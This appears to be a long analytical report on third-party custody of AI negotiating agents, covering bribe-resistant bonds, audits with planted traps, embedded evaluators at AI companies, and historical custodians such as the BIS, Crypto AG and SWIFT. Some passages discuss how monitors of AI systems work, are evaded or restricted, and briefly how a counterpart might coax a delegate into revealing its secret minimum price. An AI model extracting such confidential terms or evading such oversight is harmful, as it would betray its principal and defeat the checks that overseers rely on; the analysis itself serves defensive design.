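Concern for its reputation discourages a custodian from taking bribes on deals of its usual size, but has almost no effect when a deal is exceptionally large. A custodian that regularly handled these larger deals, for a fee of 400 each, would have 7,600 to lose and would refuse a bribe of 3,000 even without a bond. Buyers in very large deals are therefore safer with a custodian that handles such deals routinely.

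The formula should use the custodian's profit, not its full fee. If the custodian spends 3 of its fee of 4 on machines and staff, its future profits are worth only 19 and it resists bribes only up to 9.5. Competition between custodians would push fees towards cost, which saves the seller money but also makes the custodian cheaper to bribe.

The custodian's honesty also depends on who its future customers are. In the model of medieval trade, both merchants pay the judge, so a judge who favors one at the other's expense loses business. If sellers alone choose and pay the custodian, a reputation for leniency might attract them.

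Someone may also bribe one employee instead of the firm. A technician who can load files wouldn't lose the future fees or the bond, but would risk their salary, their career and perhaps prison. The bond still helps indirectly, by giving the firm a reason to watch its staff. These deterrents don't apply when a government orders the custodian to change the delegate, since the custodian may have no lawful way to refuse.

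### Bonds

The custodian gets the bond of 5,924 back, so its cost is the interest lost while the money is tied up. At 5 per cent a year, that is about 8 for the ten days between payment and shipment, in a sale where the buyer and seller gain 5,000 between them. For a promise that lasts two years, it is about 590.

One bond can't cover many large deals at once. A custodian that cheats loses its reputation only once, so it might as well take every bribe on offer. If it holds ten of the larger deals on the same day, the bribes could total 30,000 and the bond would have to be 59,924.

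If whoever judges the custodian wrongly finds a breach in one honest deal in a hundred, the custodian loses an average of 60 on each of the larger deals, in forfeited bond and lost future fees, and it will add that to its price. The buyer should receive enough of a forfeited bond to cover its loss, but no more, or it would have a reason to fake a breach.

Setting the bond by a private coin toss could deter bribery with a smaller bond on average. Suppose the seller stands to gain 60 from a successful bribe. If everyone knows the size of the bond, it has to be 44 to deter the bribe. Suppose instead that a coin toss sets the bond at 0 or 50, an average of 25, and only the custodian learns the result. The custodian would accept any bribe above 38 with no bond, and any above 63 with a bond of 50. The seller's best offer is just over 38, which the custodian refuses half the time. If the custodian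 reports the offers it refuses, and the seller then loses a deposit of more than 22, the seller can expect to lose money by offering a bribe.

### Several custodians and rotation

Requiring two of three custodians to approve any change means that the seller has to bribe at least two of them, but it saves little or nothing on bonds. A single custodian needs a bond of 5,924. With 3,000 to spend on two custodians, the seller can offer each 1,500. If the third wouldn't notice, each of the three needs a bond of 2,924, or 8,772 in total. If the third would certainly raise the alarm, the seller has to bribe it too and can offer each only 1,000. Each then needs a bond of 1,924, or 5,772 in total.

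Several custodians offer better protection than one because at least one of them may refuse a bribe. Suppose one custodian in five would report a bribe whatever its size. The chance of having at least one such custodian is 20 per cent with a single custodian and 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent, with three independent ones.

Rotation makes a corrupt relationship harder to build, and each newcomer may discover what the last custodian did. But rotating between firms reduces what each has to lose. If five firms take turns, each expects a fifth of the fees that a single firm would earn. Each firm's future business is then worth 15.2 instead of 76, so it resists bribes only up to 7.6.

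Rotating the staff inside one firm avoids this. If each new team rechecks the previous team's files and the chance of detection rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the firm resists bribes up to 60.8. The firm could also choose at random, at the last moment, who reviews a proposed change, so that the seller wouldn't know whom to bribe.

### Public logs and outside claims

A public log would list the fingerprint of every file the custodian loads, the time it was loaded and who approved it. If the log raised the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.9, the bond for the larger deal would fall from 5,924 to 3,257.

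The custodian could cheat by showing the buyer one log and the auditor another, so several independent parties should receive every entry as it appears and compare copies. A bribed custodian could also run one delegate and log another, so the log needs to be backed by a hardware report or an inspection. A detailed log also has a drawback, based on Bull's argument, because a seller could use it to check that the custodian had done what it was bribed to do.

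Another way to attack a side contract is to make it unenforceable. Boukouras (2014), in *Renegotiation-Blocking Through Financial Claims*, proposes that the parties hand out claims that compensate the holder if the parties later change their contract. If the parties know how many claims exist, they can buy them all back for almost nothing, because a claim is worthless unless the change goes ahead. If they don't know the number, they can't be sure they have them all, and a single missing claim may cost more than the change is worth.

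Boukouras extends this to hidden deals, provided that court hearings are open. In custody, the claims would pay out if a side contract were discovered. Once the seller had its retuned delegate, it would prefer not to pay the bribe, and the custodian couldn't sue for it without alerting the claim holders. A custodian that foresaw this would refuse the deal. The method fails if the seller pays in advance, or if the two have some other way to enforce the deal. It would also penalise a harmless cancellation like the one at 85 unless the claims applied only to secret changes.

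### Planted violations

Real attempts at bribery may be so rare that a custodian stops looking for retuned files. If a violation occurs once in 10,000 deals, a custodian that checks nothing and always reports no violation will be right 99.99 per cent of the time.

The economist David Rahman's 2012 paper *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* examines this kind of problem. In it, an employer secretly asks a worker to slack off now and then, and rewards the monitor for noticing. The monitor can't tell this from real slacking, so has to keep watching.

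An auditor could test the custodian by occasionally submitting altered files in the seller's name, with the seller's advance consent, and seeing whether the custodian reports them. If 1 per cent of checks are tests, a custodian that has stopped inspecting files has a 63 per cent chance of missing at least one test within 100 checks, and a 95 per cent chance within 300. The tests should use sham sales, so that no real buyer loses goods.

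The auditor could also plant fake bribes as traps. Suppose half of the offers that reach the custodian are traps, and accepting one always costs it the bribe, the bond and its future fees. The custodian would then refuse any bribe up to 1.5 times the combined value of its bond and future fees, instead of half that value. Without a bond, it would refuse bribes up to 114 instead of 38. For the larger deal, the necessary bond falls from 5,924 to 1,924. The auditor needs few traps because real bribes are rare. If sellers offer bribes in one of every 1,000 deals, the auditor needs to plant bribes in only one of every 1,000.

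The traps used to test the custodian have to be convincing. To protect a deal with 3,000 at stake, the auditor must be able to stage a deal of that size and actually offer 3,000. A corrupt auditor could also sell the custodian a list of the tests, so the person who plants them should have no other dealings with the custodian and should be replaced often.

### An intermediary accused of using its customers' bids

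A custodian can also betray its customers without taking a bribe, by using what it learns from them. Google faced this accusation over a programme called Project Bernanke. Google runs AdX, an exchange where websites auction advertising space, and supplies a tool that many advertisers use to bid there. According to the trade site Search Engine Journal, running both gave Google data that other bidders lacked.

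Project Bernanke became public by accident when Google failed to black out the relevant passages of a document it filed in a lawsuit Texas had brought against it in December 2020. According to PYMNTS's *Google's "Project Bernanke," Which Used Outsider Data To Boots Own Ads, Revealed*, the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2021 that Google had run the programme for years without telling outside advertisers.

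According to Search Engine Land, Google's Bernanke programme used records of past bids made through Google's buying tool to change its clients' bids and improve their chances of winning. This put rival buying tools at a disadvantage. Google estimated in an internal presentation that the programme would bring in $230 million in 2013 alone.

Google said in the same filing that other buying tools used data in similar ways, and a spokesperson said the claims misrepresented its technology. AdExchanger reported that the company later told Politico the states' complaint was "full of inaccuracies and lacks legal merit".

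The courts have not settled the accusation. In 2022 a federal judge in New York, P. Kevin Castel, let much of the states' case go ahead. Law Street Media's *State AGs Prevail with Preliminary Antitrust Ruling in Digital Advertising Case* lists Bernanke among the conduct he thought could support a monopolisation claim if proved. In April 2025 a court in Virginia found that Google had illegally monopolised two advertising markets. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) names four of the five practices that court condemned, and Bernanke is not among those four.

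In December 2025, in *In re: Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*, Judge Castel still called Bernanke "allegedly anticompetitive". He refused to let one advertiser sue on behalf of all users of Google's buying tool, partly because prices under Bernanke varied so widely that an average could not show which advertisers had lost money. Publishers have got further with other complaints about AdX. Claims Journal's *Google Faces $3.2 Billion Damage Claims on Ad-Tech Monopoly* (2026) reports that they may seek more than $3.2 billion at trial.

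The Google case is only a partial precedent, because Google was never a neutral custodian under an agreement with both sides, but it shows how hard it can be for customers to notice such a use of their data or prove what it cost them. A custodian that hosts many sellers' delegates would know their minimum prices, and could trade on that knowledge or sell it. Suppose this earned it 1 per deal, with a 1 per cent chance of detection. By the bribery condition, a custodian without a bond would risk only 0.76, so it would misuse the information. A bond of 24 would be enough to stop it. The agreement should also fix in advance what the custodian owes for any proven misuse, so that a seller doesn't have to work out its own loss.

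Authorities disagree about whether rules are enough to control an intermediary with interests of its own. On 2 September 2026, a court in Virginia refused to break up Google's advertising business and instead accepted most of the proposed rules of conduct. *Google's ad tech monopoly will remain, but must relax rules* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company must also appoint an antitrust monitor. A year earlier, the European Commission had fined Google €2.95 billion and told it to end an "inherent conflict of interest". PPC Land says European regulators doubted that conduct rules would work, because Google had repeatedly changed its practices to avoid detection while keeping their effects. Google has challenged the Commission's decision in court.

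The parties to a custody agreement can avoid this question, because they have no existing business to break up. They can choose a custodian that doesn't trade in the markets where its delegates bargain, and make it a breach of the agreement for the custodian to start trading there.

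## Who could serve as custodian, and who could compel it

Banning the custodian from the delegate's markets removes one conflict of interest, but the principal and the counterpart still have to find someone who can do the work and whom nobody else can secretly control. No organisation appears to offer the whole service yet, though several provide parts of it.

### Six tests for a custodian

The custodian should have no stake in the outcome. In the sale, it should earn the same fee whether or not the seller ships, and it should own no shares in the seller, the buyer or the company that trained the model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar condition, that outside experts who examine the company's models shouldn't hold equity in Anthropic.

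Lawyers disagree about whether a for-profit firm can be loyal to several parties at once. Yang and Nyarko (2026) summarise the debate in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*. Critics say that a platform can't reconcile a duty of loyalty to its users with its duty to shareholders. Defenders reply that the law often deals with people who owe duties to several parties. Yang and Nyarko think the objection is weaker when an intermediary serves two people in one transaction and makes no money from their information. A custodian that charged a flat fee and used its clients' secrets only for custody would come close to meeting those conditions.

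In one experiment, pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. A language model then interviewed each side in private and proposed a revised deal, which both sides accepted 87 per cent of the time. But they had already fixed a price they could fall back on, so they risked little by confiding in the model. A seller who tells a custodian its minimum price before bargaining starts risks more.

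The custodian also needs the technical ability to test a whole delegate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, warned that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. She added that assessing a complete agent is still expensive.

Computing capacity matters if the custodian runs the delegate. A custodian that rents its machines depends on whoever owns them, and that owner may fail the other tests.

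Legal independence means that no single government or company can order the custodian to change the delegate. This independence matters more the longer the agreement lasts. If the chance of such an order is 4 per cent a year, the chance of one arriving is about 0.1 per cent during a ten-day sale and about 8 per cent during a two-year promise.

The custodian must have enough money to operate until its last agreement ends. If it runs 100 delegates that each cost 3 a month, and their agreements have an average of ten months left, it needs 3,000 in reserve to complete them all without new business.

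Finally, both sides have to accept the custodian. They could use a method for choosing arbitrators in which each side strikes names from a list. If the list has five names and each side strikes two, at least one name remains, and each side has ruled out the two candidates it trusts least. This works only if someone both sides trust draws up the list.

### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | No stake | Technical ability | Computing | Legal independence | Money | Acceptance |
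|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial escrow firm | Strong | Fair | Weak | Weak | Fair | Strong between firms |
| Cloud company | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong | Fair |
| Non-profit evaluator | Fair | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | Fair |
| Government AI institute | Weak if its own state is involved | Strong | Fair | Weak | Strong | Weak abroad |
| International body | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong | Fair | Fair |
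| Neutral state | Fair | Fair | Weak | Fair | Strong | Fair |
| Panel of several | Strong | Strong | Fair | Fair | Fair | Strong |

**Commercial escrow firms** rarely have a stake in who wins a dispute, but most would have to rent the chips to run a delegate. They suit an ordinary sale in which the custodian only keeps a reference copy.

**Cloud companies** have the chips to run models and already lock developers out of the models they host. But Amazon and Google have each invested billions in Anthropic, whose models they host, and both sell their own models. Amazon is also one of the world's largest retailers, so a competing retailer might not want Amazon to hold its delegate's minimum prices.

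**Non-profit evaluators** know how to look for hidden behaviour in a model, but they have little money or hardware and may depend on the companies they examine to provide both.

**Government AI institutes**, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, have expert staff and public funding. Two British firms might happily use Britain's institute, but a foreign state would see it as an arm of the British government, which can change the institute's purpose at will. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own institute and gave it a new mission that June.

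**International bodies** often have legal immunity in the countries where they work. One of them, the IAEA, already holds a dangerous asset for others. Since 2019, it has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that can't buy reactor fuel elsewhere. But looking after uranium takes much less work than looking after a delegate that negotiates every day, and an international body would have to hire AI engineers and buy chips before it could start.

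**A neutral state** can pass a law to protect the custodian and can guard the building. But it would probably depend on foreign chips, and it may not stay neutral under pressure from a large trading partner.

**A panel** can combine these strengths. An escrow firm might hold the agreement, an evaluator might run the tests, and an international body might have to approve every change. The mutually trusted data centre described earlier could house the machines for two rival states, though Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

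The panel's members need to be subject to different governments. If any two of three members can approve a change and two of them are in the same country, one order can compel both, and the panel may be no safer than a single custodian.

### What a depositary is in law

A depositary holds something for others and may deal with it only on agreed terms. Under the French Civil Code, two sides in a dispute can give the disputed thing to a third person, who must hand it to whoever wins and can't give up the task early unless everyone concerned consents or there is a legitimate reason. A custodian of an agent's weights and settings needs a similar rule, because it would be of little use if it could resign on the day the buyer paid.

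Treaties have depositaries too. Under Article 76 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a depositary may be one or more states, an international organisation or the organisation's chief administrative officer. Its functions are "international in character", and it must act impartially even when it disagrees with a party about how to perform them.

Under Article 77, the depositary keeps the original text, prepares certified copies, receives signatures and notices, and tells the other states about them. It checks whether a document is in proper form, but has no general power to decide whether a state is complying with the treaty. If a state disputes how the depositary is doing its job, the depositary must tell the other states.

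Two of these duties would carry over well to AI custody. A custodian that had to report every instruction to both sides couldn't secretly obey one of them. It could also leave arguments about what a promise means to an arbitrator. Impartiality alone offers less protection. Nobody gains much by bribing a depositary to alter the original of a treaty, because the text is public and thousands of copies exist, but a delegate is private, and one altered line could be worth 30 to the seller.

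Some treaties use several depositaries because the parties can't agree on one. The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests named the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union as depositaries, so East Germany, which the United States didn't recognise, could sign in Moscow. Having several depositaries made the treaty easier to join. Requiring several custodians to approve a change serves a different purpose.

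The 1981 Algiers Accords are closer to the sale, because each side needed the other to perform. Iran held 52 American hostages, and the United States had frozen billions of dollars of Iranian assets. The two governments had broken off relations, so Algeria acted as the intermediary. They divided the work as follows:

1. The United States moved about $7.96 billion into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank.
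2. Iran let the hostages leave.
3. The Algerian government certified that all 52 had safely left Iran.
4. Algeria's central bank then told the Bank of England to release the money.

About $3.67 billion went to repay bank loans to Iran, $1.42 billion stayed in the account to cover disputed claims, and Iran received roughly $2.87 billion.

The bank therefore held the money without having to judge whether Iran had performed, which was the Algerian government's job. An AI custody agreement could separate the two tasks in the same way, with one body running the delegate and another certifying that the buyer has paid. But certifying that a delegate has treated two customers equally for two years is much harder than what Algeria had to do, which was to certify a single event that was easy to see and took a few hours.

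Under the Accords, Iran also agreed to keep money in a separate account to pay Americans who won claims against it before a new tribunal in The Hague. The account started with $1 billion, and Iran had to refill it whenever it fell below $500 million. A long agreement could require the seller to refill its deposit in a similar way, so that one proven breach wouldn't use up the security for later ones.

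### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, the AI institutions most like a custodian are the outside evaluators who work inside two AI companies. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that assesses advanced models. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic compared the six METR staff to the bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors.

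| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, for four months | A handful of models and selected safety tests, for six weeks |
| Publication | Publishes its findings without an Anthropic veto | Two public reports | Controls its report, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
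| The company's power to redact | Set categories, and Anthropic decides what falls within them | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

The OpenAI arrangements are more limited than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only some of them may talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects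 to deepen the relationships over time.

Deeper access can also give evaluators more information that they can't publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal report. Anthropic could veto the whole review but removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that this evidence had been removed.

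A British parliamentary committee then asked for the missing material. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused on 4 December because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic can see.

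A custodian can partly avoid this problem, because the counterpart needs to know much less. The custodian can tell the counterpart whether the fingerprints still match and whether the delegate passed its last set of trial orders. These are yes-or-no answers that reveal no trade secrets. The two sides can list the questions in the agreement and give the principal no right to remove any of them.

Some of the evaluators' terms are worth copying for cases where the custodian can't disclose something. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's similar right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency". A custodian should avoid another of Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which bars Apollo from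 publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If a seller's engineer told the custodian about a secret retuning, the seller would be unlikely to confirm it.

Inspecting a model protects a buyer much less than having a custodian hold it. Anthropic can change a model the day after METR examines it. The company owns the machines, and the evaluators lose their access when the agreement ends. The evaluation programmes exist to tell the public about risks, not to keep a model fixed, so this is not a fault in them. But if a buyer relied on such inspections, the seller could still retune the model between them without the buyer knowing.

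The programmes also show that independence is hard to fund. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI provides its computing, devices and desks. The two sides to a custody agreement could do better by each paying half the custodian's fee in advance, so that neither could threaten to stop paying.

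### Gold that left on a valid order

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) had about as much legal protection as a custodian can have. Governments set it up in Switzerland in 1930 to serve central banks, and its charter made the deposits it held immune from seizure in peace and war.

German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. Three days later, the directors of Czechoslovakia's central bank, under German duress, signed an order for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) to transfer 23 tonnes of gold to the account of Germany's central bank. The BIS took legal advice, treated the order as valid and carried it out within days. The gold was held at the Bank of England, which moved it from one BIS account to another.

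The German government put pressure on the depositor, not the custodian. Immunity from seizure didn't help, because on paper nobody had seized anything. Most people learned of the transfer only in May, from the British press, but the BIS could have doubted the order without inside information because the occupation was front-page news.

Czechoslovakia's central bank also had gold at the Bank of England in its own name, in the same vaults as the other stock. That gold stayed there because the British government blocked Czechoslovak accounts and was willing to block a correctly signed order.

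A government could take over a principal's office and use its signing keys to instruct the custodian of the principal's AI delegate. The agreement should let the custodian refuse a valid signature when it has good reason to think that someone forced the signer. It could also require a delay and confirmation from a second person in another country. The custodian could abuse the power to refuse, so it should be able to use that power only to keep the delegate unchanged.

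### A neutral firm with secret owners

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, many of which chose it partly because Switzerland was neutral. In 1970 the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million. The agencies had it sell many customers machines with weakened encryption, and they read those customers' messages. The German service left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

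Crypto AG's customers had little chance of finding out who owned the company. The machines worked, the company was based in Switzerland, and a Liechtenstein law firm helped to hide the owners. Rumours circulated, especially after Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992, but firm public proof came only in February 2020, when the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published the CIA's own history of the operation. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company.

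The operation also reached the Algiers negotiations. According to the Post, Iran and Algeria both used Crypto AG machines during the hostage crisis, and the director of America's National Security Agency at the time said the agency could answer about 85 per cent of President Carter's questions on Iran's reactions. Algeria could be an honest intermediary and still reveal Iran's position to the United States.

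A counterpart should ask who owns the custodian, down to named people, and who supplies its equipment. The answers may be false, so it should also insist on checks that don't depend on them. Independent engineers can compare the fingerprints of the running delegate's files with the approved ones. This would reveal a retuned file, but not whether the custodian had secretly read the seller's minimum price, because reading a file doesn't change its fingerprint.

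### A network that obeyed several governments

SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries the messages that banks use to arrange payments with one another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury secretly required it to hand over records of international transfers. The Treasury could legally do this because SWIFT kept one copy of its messages in the United States, as well as one in the Netherlands. Banks and their customers didn't know until newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. SWIFT then changed its system so that messages within Europe no longer went to the United States.

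SWIFT's backup in a second country protected it against a fire or power cut, but also put everyone's data under that country's jurisdiction. A custodian that keeps a spare copy of a delegate abroad takes the same risk.

Governments have also used SWIFT openly. In March 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks that the European Union had put under sanctions. It later let most of them back in, then suspended some again in November 2018, when the United States restored its sanctions over the EU's objections. SWIFT is a European company under European law, but it couldn't ignore the United States because its member banks needed access to dollars. In March 2022 it disconnected seven Russian banks on the EU's orders.

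The banks had at least some days or weeks of warning before these disconnections and could look for other routes. They could do nothing about the handover of records because they didn't know about it.

### A model suspended by export controls

In June 2026, US export controls led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, without anyone having to change its weights or instructions. Customers could have known that American law might affect an American model, but not when it would.

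A suspension can hurt a counterpart as much as retuning. Suppose the seller's delegate runs on such a model and the buyer pays 50 the day before the suspension. The delegate stops, the goods stay in the warehouse, and the seller keeps the money without having done anything wrong. The parties should settle in their agreement who bears this risk. The simplest rule is for the custodian to hold the payment and return it if the delegate can't order the shipment within, say, 20 days.

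Keeping the weights abroad wouldn't necessarily help. Export rules can forbid the developer from sending them there, and a later rule might forbid it from supplying repairs. A delegate built on an openly published model would be less exposed, because a government can't recall copies that are already all over the world. The two sides might accept a weaker model for that reason.

### Making an order visible

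The custodian should build its system so that an outsider can force it to stop the delegate but not to change it. People can see when a delegate has been suspended, but one that a government has secretly altered keeps working. If the machines load only files that panel members in three countries have all signed, an order to one member can't produce a working altered delegate.

A government can then only shut the service down or persuade another member's government to join in. The email company Lavabit ended up in this position in 2013, when an American court ordered it to hand over the keys that protected all its users' traffic and forbade it to tell the users. Its owner eventually gave up the keys but closed the company the same day. The users lost their email, but the closure warned them that something was wrong.

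A custodian could also publish a signed statement every day that it has received no secret orders, and stop when it receives one. This practice, known as a warrant canary, is a weak protection because a court might order the custodian to keep publishing the statement. A panel member in another country would be outside that court's reach and could speak freely.

A government might also demand changes to the delegate and have a law to support the demand, as the threat to use the Defense Production Act in the Pentagon dispute suggests.

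### When the custodian fails or changes hands

A custodian can also stop serving both sides because it runs out of money. What then happens to the property it holds depends largely on who owns it. After the cryptocurrency company Celsius went bankrupt, a New York judge ruled in January 2023 that about $4.2 billion in its interest-paying accounts belonged to the company, because its terms had transferred ownership from the customers. Those customers had to wait for repayment alongside the other creditors.

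The agreement should therefore state that the principal still owns the delegate's files and that any money held as security stays in a separate trust. The delegate could still stop running, because the machines, electricity contracts and staff are part of the custodian's business, and the person who winds it up may cut whatever loses money. In the sale, the seller would gain if the delegate stopped between payment and shipment.

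A separate company could own the machines and hold the reserve, so the custodian's other creditors couldn't reach them. The buyer and seller should also choose a successor custodian at the start and give it a copy of the encrypted files. The successor could use the fingerprints to confirm it had the right delegate. If they waited until the custodian failed, the seller could delay the move by rejecting every name the buyer suggested.

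A failing custodian can lose access to what it stores, as well as money. When Nevada's regulator acted against the digital-asset custodian Prime Trust in 2023, it said the company had been unable to open some of its older wallets since 2021 and had used customers' money to buy replacements for the assets in them. A custodian of delegates that lost its decryption keys could similarly hide the loss until somebody asked it to start a delegate from the stored files. Auditors should require this test at least once a year.

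A sale of the custodian can be harder to notice than a bankruptcy. Iron Mountain sold its software escrow business, now part of Escode, to NCC Group in 2021, so customers who had chosen Iron Mountain ended up with a different custodian. That change was harmless as far as anyone knows, but one of the parties could also buy the custodian. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. OpenAI later chose Goodfire as one of four firms to assess it.

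The agreement should give both sides notice of any sale of the custodian and let either side move the delegate to the successor custodian before the sale. The custodian should also forfeit its bond if it hides a change of owner. The threat of forfeiture might deter an ordinary company, but it wouldn't have deterred the CIA, which could easily have paid any bond that Crypto AG was likely to post.

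### What a third country solves

Putting the custodian in a third country protects it from ordinary court orders and police raids in the seller's and buyer's countries. A judge in the seller's country can still fine the seller, but can't send officers to open the custodian's machines. The location also gives a small state some protection when it deals with a large one, because the large state would have to pressure the host country publicly or take the diplomatic risk of doing so secretly.

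This protection depends on who runs the building. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American companies must hand over data they control in response to a valid order, wherever the data is. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked an executive of Microsoft's French subsidiary to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French approval. The executive could not, but said that no such transfer had ever happened. A delegate on an American company's servers in Switzerland would be similarly exposed to American orders.

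The host country's government is another risk, which a treaty can reduce. Estonia keeps backup copies of important state records in a data centre in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that gives the site protection similar to an embassy's, so the Luxembourg authorities can't enter without Estonia's permission. A host could grant a custodian the same protection. But Luxembourg holds data for one friendly state, while a custodian would need the host to stay out even during a bitter dispute between the two sides.

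The host country may also decide who can act for the depositor. Venezuela kept about 31 tonnes of gold at the Bank of England. In 2019 Britain recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president, while Nicolás Maduro still controlled the government. Each man's appointees claimed the right to give orders about the gold. Britain's Supreme Court held in 2021 that the courts had to follow the British government's view of who was president. If a state deposited a delegate abroad and then had a coup, the host's foreign ministry could in effect choose who could withdraw it. The agreement could avoid this by naming a court or panel to decide, and by requiring the custodian to keep the delegate unchanged until that body rules.

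One side can also stop regarding the host country as neutral during a long agreement. Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia within days of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Russia has since refused to treat it as neutral. A Swiss custodian that was acceptable to a Russian principal in January would have been unacceptable by March, when it already held the delegate. The two sides should therefore name a second host country when they sign, because they may be unable to agree on one after either side loses faith in the first.

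## Theft and leaks from the custodian

A neutral host country offers better protection against governments than against thieves. Custody increases the risk of theft because a seller that deposits its delegate usually keeps its own copy. Thieves can then target either copy, and engineers at both the seller and the custodian can access the files. If a thief has a 2 per cent chance per year of getting the files from the seller and a 1 per cent chance of getting them from the custodian, custody raises the yearly risk of theft from 2 per cent to about 3 per cent.

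Developers have apparently already lost models through people they had trusted with a copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts at least one permanent leak, and arguably a second, of a model that was then among the best available. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta had sent its model to approved researchers, and somebody posted it online about a week later. Mistral's chief executive blamed the leak of its model on an employee of an early customer.

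A custodian also stores many owners' delegates in one place. Suppose a break-in costs a thief 1,000 and a stolen delegate is worth 100. Robbing one owner would lose the thief money, but robbing a custodian that holds delegates for 50 owners would yield 5,000. The custodian therefore needs much stronger defences than any single owner does, though it can divide the cost among all 50 owners.

Some owners would still be safer with a custodian. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. But depositing a copy doesn't protect the original, so an owner is safer only if it also moves or deletes its own copy.

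### What a thief could take

RAND points out that reproducing a leading model takes all the computing, data and know-how that went into it, but a thief who has the weights can run the model with only some computing power and knowledge of its structure, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The owner can't make the weights secret again or restrict how the thief uses the model. But if the seller built its delegate on an openly published model and left the weights unchanged, a thief gains nothing by stealing them.

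The configuration may be worth more to a buyer than the weights. In the earlier sale, the seller's cost is 30 and the price is 50. A buyer who learns that the delegate will accept 30 can offer 31, and the seller's gain falls from 20 to 1. The seller would probably never know, because a buyer with stolen information looks like one who bargains hard. Raising the minimum price wouldn't fully repair the damage, because the seller would lose some sales that it wants.

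The two secrets also need different defences because they differ so much in size. A large model's weights can take up a terabyte or more. If the custodian's machines could send out only one megabyte a day, copying a terabyte would take about 2,700 years. The minimum price is two digits long, so a technician could read it off a screen and remember it.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with research know-how, some of which can pass to an outsider in a brief conversation. It concludes that computer security alone isn't enough and recommends dividing the information so that few people ever hold all of it. The paper doesn't discuss bargaining limits, but a minimum price is at least as easy to pass on.

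Even without a theft, a buyer could try to persuade the delegate to reveal its minimum price. The custodian could prevent this by keeping the minimum out of the model and putting it in a small program that blocks any deal below it. The delegate would bargain less well without access to the minimum, and the buyer could still learn something about it by making a series of rising offers.

The custodian also holds passwords, such as the one for the seller's warehouse, which a thief could use to order goods for themselves. The warehouse should therefore accept only orders that match a logged payment. The seller should never deposit the key it uses to sign its own contracts, since a thief could use it to sign anything in the seller's name. The custodian can sign with a separate key that covers only the delegate's deals.

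### The key-escrow debate

In 1993 the American government introduced the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose keys would be held in escrow so that the police could read the messages it protected. Later proposals would have had private companies keep the keys. Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists examined the idea in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) and concluded that such systems would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than ordinary encryption. The government gave up the plan in 2000. When British and American leaders asked for similar access fifteen years later, all eleven returned to the subject, with four new co-authors, in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015).

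Three of their objections apply directly to the custody of AI delegates. The first is that staff may abuse their access out of greed or ideology, or under blackmail. The 1997 report found no reason to expect key holders to prevent this better than other institutions had. The later paper adds that outsiders can use stolen personnel files to pressure staff for years. A custodian should therefore guard its staff records almost as carefully as it guards the delegates.

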